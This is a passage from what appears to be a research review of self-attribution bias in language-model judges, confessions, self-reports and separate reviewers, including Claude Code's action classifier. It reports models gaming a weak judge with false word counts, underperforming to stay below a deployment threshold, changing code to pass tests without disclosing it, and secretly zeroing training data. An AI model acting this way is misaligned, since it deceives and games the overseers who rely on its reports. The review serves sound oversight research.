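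Sol's excess is about twice the 0.42-point gap between first and second place in the overall ranking. Sol ranked itself first, while the other two judges ranked Claude Opus 5 first.

The formula assumes that a strict judge lowers every model's score by about the same amount, but Sol was stricter with stronger models. It scored the strongest ones from other companies 1.2 to 1.8 points lower than the other judges did, and took less off weak models, whose scores were already low. Including the weak models makes Sol look less strict than it was with its real competitors. Against only the four strongest models from other companies, the excess in its score for itself is about 1.3 points.

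### Preference without a belief about authorship

Unlike tests of self-attribution bias, these experiments don't change who the judge thinks wrote the work. The medical study and *K-Bench* compare one model with other models, which may differ from it in knowledge and taste as well as in whether they wrote the work. If training has taught a model that good medical answers cite guidelines, it will write answers that do so and rank such answers highly, whether or not it recognises any of them as its own.

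Preference for related models also suggests that something other than a belief in authorship is involved. On the programming task of Pombal and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B had a ratio of 5.97 for its own failures and 8.95 for those of GPT-5, the other OpenAI model in the study, so it was more lenient toward GPT-5 than toward itself. It could have mistaken GPT-5's programs for its own, but the two models may also share habits and blind spots. In *K-Bench*, Sol was also unusually generous to a sibling model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Brueckner and colleagues could not tell whether Sol recognised the family or simply disagreed with the other judges about quality.

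Chae and colleagues found no clear shared self-preference in their unlabelled experiment. This is consistent with self-preference coming from style or familiarity, but also with it coming from recognition, since a judge has little to recognise in ready-made sentences.

To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to change whether a judge believes it wrote a text, without changing the text or any author labels. Ackerman and Panickssery's method of altering a model's internal activations might do this, if combined with quality ratings. Until someone tries it, a high rating for unlabelled work is weak evidence that the judge believed it wrote that work.

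## Explanations of why authorship changes the audit

Models rated a code patch higher when it appeared in their own turn, but mostly when they had actually written it. Telling a model "you wrote this" made little difference. Ratings of email clicks shifted even though the experimenters had supplied every action. At least six explanations could account for some of this pattern, and more than one may be true.

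### Familiarity and shared ignorance

On the familiarity account, a model treats predictable text as trustworthy, and its own text is usually the most predictable. On the shared-ignorance account, the same gap in a model's knowledge that causes a bug also keeps the model from detecting it. Both accounts give good reason to expect a model to overrate its own work, but neither alone can explain why a model rates the same patch differently depending on whether it believes it wrote the patch.

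If a rating depends only on the patch and on what the model knows and finds familiar, it has the form

rating = *g*(patch, model).

Moving the patch from the user's message to the model's turn changes neither input, so

rating in own turn − rating in user's message = *g*(patch, model) − *g*(patch, model) = 0.

The measured difference isn't zero, so the context must matter too. Chae and colleagues make a similar argument about labels. Their scores changed with the label, even though the story ingredients were equally familiar to a judge under both labels.

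A patch is probably easier to predict right after a request to write it than when someone pastes it into a message, so familiarity could still explain the leniency. But this explanation depends on where the patch appears, not on who wrote it, so the model should be just as lenient toward another model's patch that it finds equally predictable in that position. Shared ignorance could also make a bias worse without causing it, since a judge that can't tell whether a patch works has more reason to rely on clues such as who wrote it.

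### Consistency with earlier turns

Developers train chat models on conversations in which the assistant behaves as one coherent agent. When the assistant writes a patch, it implies that the patch works, and a low rating a moment later would contradict that. The model may therefore tend to rate the patch as a consistent agent would. Khullar and colleagues describe the earlier output as a commitment that biases later judgment, and they suspect that training for coherence is partly responsible. Common training datasets contain few self-corrections, which fits this account.

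Kumaran and colleagues suggest why this habit might be useful. In some theories of human confidence, people treat their own choice as evidence that it was right, because they presumably had a reason for it. An agent that can't recheck every earlier step may benefit from assuming its past decisions were sound. But when the task is to audit one of those decisions, the assumption is circular because it presupposes what the audit is supposed to test.

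Consistency explains why a new conversation mostly removes the bias on code. It has trouble explaining why patches from other models got little extra leniency in the same position. If an earlier turn commits the model, an inserted patch should commit it too.

### Recognition of the model's own text

Recognition could fill that gap. A model may stand by an earlier turn only if the turn reads like something it would have written, and an inserted click can easily read that way. On this combined account, a model rates a long text leniently only if the text appears in one of its own earlier turns and the model actually wrote it.

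Self-recognition alone explains the results less well, because models didn't favour their own patches in a new conversation. Chae and colleagues suggest a broader version, in which a model favours whatever it treats as its own, whether it inferred this from the text or read it on a label. If so, labelling work as the model's own should have about as much effect as placing it in the model's own turn. On code the label had less effect, although the models may not have believed it.

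### More scrutiny for users

People who paste code into a chat often want to know what is wrong with it, so the replies in training data presumably often criticize it. After an assistant writes code, the conversation more often moves on. A model could learn from this to look for faults in users' messages and not in its own turns, without representing who wrote the code.

This is the simplest account, and it fits the results on inserted arithmetic errors, which models corrected more often when they appeared in a user's message. But it also predicts leniency toward anything in the assistant's turn, and that prediction fails for code. It could still explain part of the shift on email clicks, where the experiment had no on-policy actions for comparison.

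### Imitation of people

Training text contains many examples of people defending their own work. A model that has learned to predict what an author says about "my code" may produce the same defence when a prompt says the model wrote the code. Telling the model it is the author should be enough to cause this, which fits the experiments that put a model in the role of the agent that had failed. Imitation gives no obvious reason why a patch's real author should matter, unless a style unlike the model's own makes it harder for the model to respond as the author.

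Models also imitate human biases selectively. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) reran classic psychology experiments on open-weight models, sometimes naming the experiment in the prompt. One was Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which a participant hears everyone else give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. GPT-OSS-120B followed the group in 83 percent of trials when the prompt named the experiment and in none when it didn't.

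In Bose's scenarios, the same model showed no sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already spent on it. Yet Khullar and colleagues report self-attribution bias in every model they tested, including this one. The bias is therefore unlikely to come from a general imitation of human stubbornness, although Bose's scenarios were about business projects and not the model's own output.

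### Predictions compared with results

In the table, a fresh context means a new conversation with no statement of who wrote the work. The last row gives the experimental results.

| Explanation | Needs own-turn framing? | Needs on-policy text? | Follows a bare label? | Survives a fresh context? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Yes | No | Weakly | No |
| Recognition | No | Yes | Yes, if believed | Yes |
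| Consistency that requires recognition | Yes | Yes, for long texts | Weakly | No |
| Familiarity | No | Mostly | No | Yes |
| More scrutiny for users | Yes | No | No | No |
| Imitation of people | No | No | Yes | No |
| Shared ignorance | No | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Experimental results | Yes for code | Mostly for code, no for clicks | Little for code, clearly for stories | Mostly no for code ratings, but models still miss their own errors |

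The account in which consistency requires recognition fits the code results best, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the account combines two others in a way that suits those results. Labels also affected story ingredients, which suggests that imitation, or the broader version of recognition, plays some part when work has no right answer.

### Cognitive dissonance in people and in GPT-4o

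Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, holds that people feel discomfort when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and often change the belief to relieve it. In the usual test, the induced-compliance experiment, a student who opposes a tuition increase might write an essay in favour of one. The theory predicts that the student's attitude will shift toward the essay's position if the student feels free to refuse, but will change little if someone orders the student to write it, because the order explains the behaviour.

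Daryl Bem's self-perception theory predicts much the same result without assuming that people feel discomfort. It holds that people work out their attitudes partly by looking at what they have done, as an observer would. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, which covers how avatars influence their users, reports that researchers came to think self-perception applies when attitudes are vague and dissonance applies when belief and action clearly contradict each other. Bem's theory is easier to apply to a language model, since it requires only a record of past behaviour.

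In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran an induced-compliance experiment on GPT-4o. The model wrote a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, or a neutral one about the normal distribution, and then rated Putin on four questions. The researchers told it not to base its answers on the essay. In the second of two studies, which had 900 runs, they told GPT-4o in half the prompts to write a particular essay, and in the other half that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. The table shows the average ratings of Putin in standard deviations, where higher numbers are more favourable.

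| Essay | Ordered | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Neutral | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the positive and negative conditions was 1.76 when the prompt gave an order and 2.32 when it offered a choice, so about three quarters of the larger gap appeared without any choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may come from having a one-sided essay in the context. They attribute the rest to a functional analogue of the human self. The effect of choice remained after they adjusted for another model's ratings of the essays' quality, so better essays don't seem to explain it.

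Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study and added a condition in which the user supplied the essay. GPT-4o's ratings moved toward the essay's position whoever had written it. They conclude that the model is responding to its context in general. They also conclude that, because small changes in wording often have surprising effects on models, sensitivity to an offer of choice is not evidence of a self.

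That is a strong objection to reading the main shift as dissonance, but it is weaker against the effect of choice, which the first study didn't vary. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues respond that they had claimed only mimicry of human dissonance, not sentience, and that new data refute the criticism.

The effect of choice in people is also less well established than textbooks suggest. Vaidis and Sleegers (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, report that students who chose to write the essay didn't change their attitudes significantly more than students who had no choice. Writing the essay did shift attitudes more than writing a neutral one. GPT-4o behaved more like the textbook account than these students did, perhaps because its training text often describes the classic result.

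The larger limitation for self-review is that GPT-4o rated Putin, not its own essay. The experiment shows that what a model has written can influence its later opinions on the same subject, but not that the model judges the writing itself more favorably.

### Commitment and memory for past choices

Research on escalation of commitment resembles an audit more closely. In an experiment published in 1976, Barry Staw had business students decide how a company should spend its research money. When the chosen division then did badly, students who had picked it themselves gave it more new funding than students who had inherited the same decision. A coding agent asked to approve its own patch is in a similar position to the students who made the choice, although it has no money or reputation to lose.

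People can also misremember a past decision in its favour. Mara Mather, Eldar Shafir and Marcia Johnson found in 2000 that people later credited the option they had chosen with more of the good features, and the rejected option with more of the bad ones. Linda Henkel and Mather then gave some people false reminders of what they had chosen, and these people remembered whichever option the reminder named more favourably, so believing they had chosen it was enough. A model's bias can't work through faulty memory in quite this way, because the patch is still in its context and it can read the code again.

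### Whether choosing changes a preference

The classic evidence that choices change preferences comes from Jack Brehm's 1956 free-choice experiment. As *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains, participants rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower.

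Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that this can happen even if nobody's preferences change. Ratings are imprecise, so two posters with equal ratings may differ in how much a person really likes them. The choice then reveals which one the person liked more all along. Suppose the real difference is one point, and the person picks the preferred poster with probability *c*. With no change in preference, the expected gap between the chosen and rejected posters in the second ratings is

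*c* × 1 + (1 − *c*) × (−1) = 2*c* − 1.

If people pick the poster they prefer 90 percent of the time, a gap of 0.8 points appears even when their preferences haven't changed, but if they choose at random, there is no gap. Brad Sagarin and John Skowronski also relied on this effect of randomness in their reply to Chen and Risen, arguing that the criticism matters less the more random the choices are, according to *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a study of preferences for smells.

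Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan avoided the problem with a blind choice, also in 2010. Their participants believed they were choosing between options that appeared too briefly to see, but the options were dummies, so the choice couldn't reveal a preference. According to *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, a later study of preferences for faces, people liked the supposedly chosen option more afterwards, but only if they thought they had chosen it themselves rather than a computer choosing it for them.

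Chen and Risen's argument also applies to the multiple-choice experiments on self-attribution bias, in which the model likewise rated the options, chose one, and rated them again. If the first ratings were noisy, the model would tend to choose the option it already favoured, and that option's rating would rise the second time. Presenting the other options as the answer doesn't solve this problem, because the model's real choice still determines which option counts as its own. The patch experiments avoid it because the model doesn't choose between options it has rated.

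### Assigning an opinion to a model

Researchers can give a model the equivalent of a blind choice by picking an answer and attributing it to the model. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, did this with 78 moral dilemmas and a seven-point scale. They took a position the model had not favoured and described it as the previous answer of the model, the user or another AI. They then counted how often the model gave the assigned position a higher probability than its original answer.

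GPT-4o adopted the position 91 percent of the time when it was supposedly the model's own, 44 percent when it was the user's and 17 percent when it was another AI's. The gap between the model's own position and another AI's was much smaller in five mostly newer models, ranging from 5 points for GPT-5.4 to 27 for Qwen-3.7-Max. The word "your" mattered most. On a smaller set of dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted the position in 81 percent of cases when the prompt said "Note that your previous answer was ..." and in 13 percent when the researchers removed "your".

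This is good evidence that attribution can change a model's stated opinion without revealing a preference it already had. It is less clearly evidence of bias, because the dilemmas ask for the model's own view, and a report of what it said before is relevant to that, as self-perception theory would suggest. A label may have had less effect on code because whether a patch works doesn't depend on what the model said about it.

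Wang and Koch also gave the models an argument for their original answer. Seven of the eight models kept between 26 and 47 percent of the positions they had adopted, and the supposed source made no clear difference. They infer that attribution helps a model adopt a position but not keep it. But GPT-4o adopted few positions attributed to another AI, and these were probably on dilemmas where its original preference was weakest. Such positions would be easier to keep, which could hide an effect of attribution.

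### A test inside the model

Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by strengthening or weakening a pattern of internal activity similar to the one that made Llama 3 8B claim or disown a text. They would do this while a model reads patches with known test results, then ask it for a rating. The remaining explanations predict different changes in leniency.

| Explanation | Own patch in own turn, pattern weakened | Another model's patch in own turn, pattern strengthened | Own patch in user's message, pattern strengthened |
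|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency that requires recognition | Disappears | Appears | No change |
| Recognition or imitation | Disappears | Appears | Appears |
| More scrutiny for users | No change | No change | No change |

The experiment would need controls, because such a pattern may not be specific to authorship and strengthening it might make every rating more favourable. Researchers should also try random patterns of the same strength, and check whether the ratings of broken patches rise more than those of working ones. Gemma 3 27B and the GPT-OSS models would be suitable because their weights are public and the original experiments included them.

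A second measurement could show whether the model fails to detect the fault or detects it but rates it too leniently. Researchers could show the model patches in new conversations, train a simple classifier on its internal activity to tell working patches from broken ones, and then apply the classifier when the patches are in the model's own turn. If the classifier still separates them but the model's ratings don't, the model has detected the fault and is rating it too leniently, as the consistency account would predict. If the classifier fails too, the model may not have examined the patch closely, which would favour the scrutiny account. The classifier could also fail because the new format changes how the model represents code, so researchers would have to test it on other models' patches in the same position.

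Neither test separates recognition from imitation. Researchers could try to separate them by comparing versions of one model from successive stages of training, as others have done with OLMo 3 to study how certain it is about its own text. If the bias is an imitation of people, it should already appear in the base version when a transcript presents the patch as the speaker's own work. If it appears only after chat training, examples of people defending their own actions in the original training text are unlikely to be enough to produce it.

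## Self-reports requested in the same conversation

Despite the bias, developers have good reasons to ask an agent about its work in the same conversation. The agent's context already contains the user's instructions, the files it read and the commands it ran. A follow-up question also takes little compute, because the software can store intermediate results for every token the model processes and reuse them later. If a coding session has 100,000 tokens and the question has 50, the model only has to process the 50 new ones before it answers, while a separate monitor has to process the whole session.

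A model reporting on its own action in the same conversation may also have information that isn't in the transcript. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that such a model can draw on its internal activations from the original task, including reasoning it never put into words.

The model doesn't need to have done the work itself to have this knowledge. Another copy of the model would rebuild the same activations if it received the same transcript in the same turns. A different model couldn't, and neither could a copy that sees the work in a user's message. The format that gives access to this knowledge therefore also produces self-attribution bias.

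### A report rewarded only for honesty

OpenAI's confessions method, which Manas Joglekar and colleagues introduced in December 2025, uses training to make such reports more trustworthy. After the model answers, a system message asks for a confession, in which the model lists the objectives a good answer should have met, says whether its answer met each one and why, and adds any uncertainties or conflicts. A judge model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a task keeps that reward and can earn a second one by admitting what it did.

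Barak and colleagues, who worked on the original method, use a programming task to explain why they expect honesty to win. Suppose an honest solution has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50 percent chance of fooling them. The trick then earns more reward. In the confession, however, admitting the trick earns more if

P(judge accepts a true admission) > P(judge accepts a false denial).

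A model that rigged a test can show exactly how it did so, so its admission may be more convincing than a denial, even if denials succeed half the time. Critics of the method have objected that when the misconduct is subtle, a denial can be more convincing than an admission. If the judge would accept a denial 99.9 percent of the time but a complicated true explanation only 95 percent of the time, the model does better by lying.

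The inequality also assumes that the model knows it did something wrong. A model that wrongly thinks its patch works will honestly report that it works. Barak and colleagues found that models more often failed to confess when they were confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose. Rewarding honesty therefore works better against concealment than against a sincere but lenient judgment.

In one test of the method, a model had to write sentences with prescribed numbers of words. A weak judge that was bad at counting scored its answers and its confessions. The model learned to put false word counts such as "(12)" after its sentences, and the judge caught fewer violations in the answers over time. Yet the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100 percent, which is encouraging because the same judge scored both. But the researchers didn't train a comparison model on the task without rewarding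 its confessions, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from that reward.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training, using tests unlike the training tasks. When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to name the bad behavior as the reason it failed an objective, and less likely to say only that it was unsure. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to write more thorough reports, which are more likely to mention a fault.

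On one test, confessions seemed to get worse. The model had learned that developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50 percent. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit.

### The same format as the lenient ratings

A confession comes in the turn after the answer, as in the previous-turn format, where models rated their own patches too generously. The LessWrong reader who proposed comparing average suspicion scores wrote that confessions use this format and asked Khullar and colleagues whether monitors using it are more lenient toward themselves than toward other models. One of the researchers replied with the grids of ratings for code patches. The reader concluded from the previous-turn grid that the answer was "a straightforward 'Yes'" and was somewhat surprised.

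That answer comes from numerical ratings of code and may not apply fully to confessions. Checking each objective separately could make the model less generous to itself, or it could still be a little too generous about every objective. Barak and colleagues want to know whether a model's confessions are more accurate when it reports on its own transcript than on another model's. Access to its own activations could help, but the ratings suggest that this benefit would have to outweigh a bias in its own favor. Any such bias already lowers the accuracy measured in tests of confessions, because the model in those tests is reporting on its own actions.

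Reasoning left in the conversation may also mislead the model. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), models judged their answers immediately after giving them. Their approval rates were similar to those of the same models acting as outside judges that could see the reasoning, but very different from those of outside judges that couldn't. A persuasive argument can apparently sway a judge regardless of who wrote the argument. The researchers had removed the reasoning in the previous-turn tests on code, so this doesn't explain those results, but it could add to the bias when a developer leaves the reasoning in.

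### What models disclose

Models without special training often give incomplete accounts of their misconduct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating, such as attacks on systems outside the task, in its cybersecurity tests and found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), the models didn't consistently acknowledge this when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said it was allowed. They may have been lenient toward their own conduct, or they may have understood the rules differently. AISI didn't report how the same models judged other models' cheating, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

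A model can notice a problem and still report it incompletely. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), coding agents faced a test that contradicted the specification, and many changed their code to pass it. In 467 cheating episodes, the agents recognized the conflict in their reasoning 97 percent of the time but explained it clearly in their final reports only 30 percent of the time. Kimi K3 explained it in 70 of its 83 episodes, while Gemini 3.6 Flash explained it in none of its 120. Nobody asked the agents directly what they had done.

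A direct question can lead a model to disclose actions it did not volunteer. Anthropic describes a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced data in a training pipeline with zeros, let the run appear successful, and disclosed the change only when someone asked directly.

Giving the model a section of a form for reporting problems seems less effective. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave 100 logs to GPT-5.6 Sol, each containing a data query that had never returned. The model had to answer a question that depended on the missing data and add a structured record with a section for unresolved matters. In about 70 percent of the records, it said that nothing was unresolved. The records mentioned the missing data in all 30 cases where the written answer did, and in none of the other 70.

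In a preliminary check, Rocchia asked directly whether any data was missing, and the model answered yes for all 110 logs. All of them were missing data, so a model that always answered yes would have done just as well. The model also hadn't produced the logs, so the experiment shows the limits of a form without testing a confession about the model's own work.

A model can also change its answer simply because it is asked a follow-up question. In an experiment in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, seven models chose between smaller immediate rewards and larger later ones. A sentence about being under pressure made the models discount later rewards 2.8 times as steeply in a new conversation, but 12.6 times as steeply when they had already answered once. The researchers infer that models take a repeated question as a request to answer differently. If an agent denies cheating and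 then admits it when the developer asks again, the admission may partly be a response to being asked twice.

### Lenient but still informative

A lenient report can still tell a developer something. Its value depends on how much more often the model admits a fault in broken work than in working code:

odds that the patch is broken after the report = odds before × P(report | broken) / P(report | working).

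Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 percent of patches are broken, and that the author admits a fault in 30 percent of the broken ones and 2 percent of the working ones. An admission raises the chance that a patch is broken from 20 to 79 percent, while a denial lowers it only to 15 percent. This author misses most of its own faults, so its denial is a poor reason to merge a patch, but its admissions are worth acting on.

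False admissions can greatly reduce this value. If the author also falsely admitted faults in 20 percent of working patches, an admission would raise the chance that a patch is faulty to only 27 percent. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, on 17.5 to 20 percent of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5 percent.

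The wording of the request also affects self-reports. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that, in the main experiment, models always acknowledged hints when told to report them. With the same instruction, they also reported hints in 68.2 percent of trials that contained none. A prompt that gets more admissions may therefore make each one less informative.

Training can make a model's self-reports much more informative. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li et al. (2026) trained models to admit factual errors and then asked them about hidden objectives. They measured detection with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed objectives and false alarms. The trained models scored 0.98, while the original model, which lied, scored 0.

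Training a model to be honest doesn't necessarily make it as strict with its own mistakes as with mistakes it wouldn't make. Chaurasia, Tan and Li, in *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, trained one version of GPT-4.1 to admit wrong answers it would never give, and another to admit mistakes it really makes. Both versions later rejected 89 percent of wrong answers that GPT-4.1 would never give. When the wrong answer was one it does give, the version trained on its real mistakes rejected 47 percent and the other 27 percent. An honest report would therefore still miss many of the model's own errors. The model may sincerely believe many of these answers, so the lower rates could come from ignorance rather than from a belief about authorship.

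Training the model on its own mistakes also carried over less well to new situations. Chaurasia and colleagues inserted right or wrong answers and told the model to defend them and conceal any mistake. The version trained on answers it would never give confessed more often to wrong answers than to right ones, by 48 points. For the version trained on its own mistakes, the difference was only 5 points.

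### Whether the author has private knowledge

If a model has private knowledge of why it acted, it should be able to explain its behavior better than another model that sees the same prompt and output. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes this as the standard for introspection.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behavior more than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answers. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models had a similar advantage in explaining themselves, even over more capable models, though they often needed training first.

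Other evidence is less favorable. In experiments covered by *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a simple classifier given only a representation of the input did as well as the model reporting on itself, so such reports may not require private knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the results on privileged access mixed.

In *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026), Zhou, Sang and colleagues tested whether an answer depended on a suggestion from the user, a question a developer might ask. They asked models to end each answer with a line naming the information they had relied on, or "none". They call the ability to name this information "self-attribution", though it is unrelated to self-attribution bias.

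To determine whether the suggestion had influenced the model, the researchers removed it and asked the question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer with it but gave that answer at most once without it. They counted it as not influential if the model had given a different answer with it, or gave the suggested answer at least three times without it. They left out cases where the suggested answer appeared exactly twice without it. The score was again balanced accuracy, this time for distinguishing influential suggestions from non-influential ones.

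Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where chance is 0.50. Nine of them credited only 1 to 31 percent of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71 percent, but it also credited 65 percent of the suggestions that had made no difference. These results fit the earlier finding that coding agents often present a user's wrong idea as their own.

Zhou and colleagues then trained smaller models on the models' own answers, correcting only the final line, a method they call CREDIT. The table gives balanced accuracy for three of these models, first on all answers and then only on those that agreed with the suggestion.

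| Model | All answers, before | All answers, after | Agreeing answers, before | Agreeing answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The scores on all answers overstate how much the models know about themselves. Anyone can score 0.76 to 0.89 by crediting the suggestion whenever it matches the answer. On agreeing answers that rule does no better than chance, so the last two columns are more informative. Even there, a model might do well by estimating whether a question is too hard for it to answer unaided. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect. A stronger test would be to train a second model to make the same judgments about the first and see whether it does worse.

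The training had to target the final line. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning instead, its reasoning scored 0.74 but its final answers stayed at 0.50. After training only on users' suggestions, the model also got worse at reporting whether it had relied on a tool's output, with its score falling from 0.72 to 0.53.

The models in this study made their statements along with their answers, so the results don't show whether asking later would make the statements more or less accurate. A developer can also check a suggestion's influence without asking the model, by running the task several times without the suggestion. Zhou and colleagues still treat this as the reference standard, although it takes more computation with each additional piece of information to check.

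## Separating the reviewer from the author

The simplest remedy for a biased self-review is to paste the finished work into a new conversation and ask for the review there. Khullar and colleagues used this format as the baseline in their coding experiment, and monitors ranked working patches above broken ones almost perfectly. *Cross-Context Review* estimates that such a review takes about 5,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 or more for a typical working session. A follow-up question in the original session can still take less computation if the software has stored the session's intermediate results.

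### Reviewing in a new session

*Cross-Context Review*, first released in March 2026 and later revised, tested how well a model finds errors in each kind of session. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each item contained five planted errors, such as a function that counted Saturdays as business days. The same model then reviewed every item three times under each of four conditions. The figures are percentages.

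| Review | What the reviewer sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| New session with the request | The original request and the work | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| New session, work only | The work | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |

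Precision is the share of reported errors that were among the planted ones, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer reported. For each review, F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The second review in the same session controls for the effect of looking twice. It did no better than a single review, and significantly worse than a review in a new session (adjusted *p* = 0.004). Developers who want a second review would therefore do better to run it in a new session.

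The evidence that a new session beats a single review in the old one is much weaker. The difference of 1.5 points is not significant (*p* = 0.26). The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage, but that result came from only the first run, where the new session scored 37.2. In the other two runs it scored 25.0 and 23.7. The revision leaves out one run of the single same-session review because 92 percent of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. With that run included, the advantage would have been significant.

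These results don't contradict the much larger effect on code ratings, because the experiment is a poor test of self-attribution bias. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a later paper by the same author, reports that the model had planted the errors in separate sessions. The reviewers were therefore looking for deliberate errors, not mistakes the model had made while writing. They also had to list faults instead of giving a rating, and a model might list a fault but still rate the work generously. Language also complicates the comparison, because the scoring software looked for keywords from Korean descriptions of the errors, but reviews in new sessions were in English and those in the old session were in Korean.

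More rounds of review in new sessions don't seem to help. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) had a fresh copy of the author respond to the reviewer's questions before another fresh reviewer looked at the work. According to Song's summary, the extra rounds produced 62 percent more false alarms without finding more of the planted errors.

### Choosing what the reviewer sees

A developer who opens a new conversation has to decide what to copy into it. In *Cross-Context Review*, including the original request lowered F1 from 28.6 to 23.8, though this difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057). When Song used models from other companies as reviewers, including the request lowered F1 by 2.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and raised it by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Song didn't test these small differences for significance.

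Some reviews are impossible without the request. A reviewer needs a description of the bug to tell whether a patch fixes it, and needs to know what the user allowed to tell whether an agent may delete a file.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a separate Claude model decides whether the agent may take actions that could do real damage. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, such as the commands it wants to run, but not the agent's own prose or the output of its tools. Anthropic says it removes the prose because the agent could otherwise persuade the classifier with a bad argument, for example that the user had already approved the action. Removing the tool output keeps out hostile instructions that someone may have planted in a file or web page.

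Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Including the agent's messages and the tool output made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked others that users had plainly requested.

The chosen version blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the published false-alarm rate. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that had exceeded the user's authorization, and 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate on real actions could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent.

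The check became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary requests for approval. They caught it 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than developers working on their own projects. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research added synthetic attacks to real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment it was protecting.

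None of these figures isolates the effect of authorship. Removing the agent's prose and the tool output shortened the transcript and took away persuasive arguments, and either change could explain the improvement. Anthropic published no comparison in which the same tool calls appeared in the classifier's own turn, or in which the classifier believed another company's model had made them.

### Disguising the author

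A model in a new conversation may still favor work that looks like its own. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to prevent this by replacing two words in a model's answer with synonyms before that model judged it. The models had answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each model then compared its own answer with another model's, in pairs where only one was right.

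The synonym swaps made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. When its own answer was wrong, GPT-OSS-20B picked the right one 31.4 percent of the time after the swap, up from 28.3 percent before. Mistral Small improved from 26.8 to 33.5 percent. The swaps don't seem to have worked by making the answers worse. People who compared 500 examples before and after the change saw no difference in quality, and the same swaps affected judges less when neither answer was their own.

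Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker self-recognition, but the result for Mistral Small is hard to explain that way. It identified its own answers correctly in only 8.3 percent of cases before the synonym swap and 7.1 percent after it, so its self-recognition had little room to fall. The swap may instead have made its answers less predictable, and judges tend to favor text they find predictable.

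The researchers also tried a more thorough disguise, having each judge paraphrase the competing answer so that both answers were in the judge's style. This increased both self-recognition and the preference for the judge's own wrong answers. With no difference in style left, the judges apparently chose the answer they agreed with, an effect Mahbub and Feng call "shared belief". A disguise can't remove this source of favoritism, because a judge has to rely on its own view of which answer is right.

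Disguising authorship can also make a judge stop voting for some of its own correct answers. Across all pairs with one right answer, six of nine judges became more accurate after the synonym swap, with changes ranging from a gain of 5.4 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to a loss of 2.8 for DeepSeek-V3.

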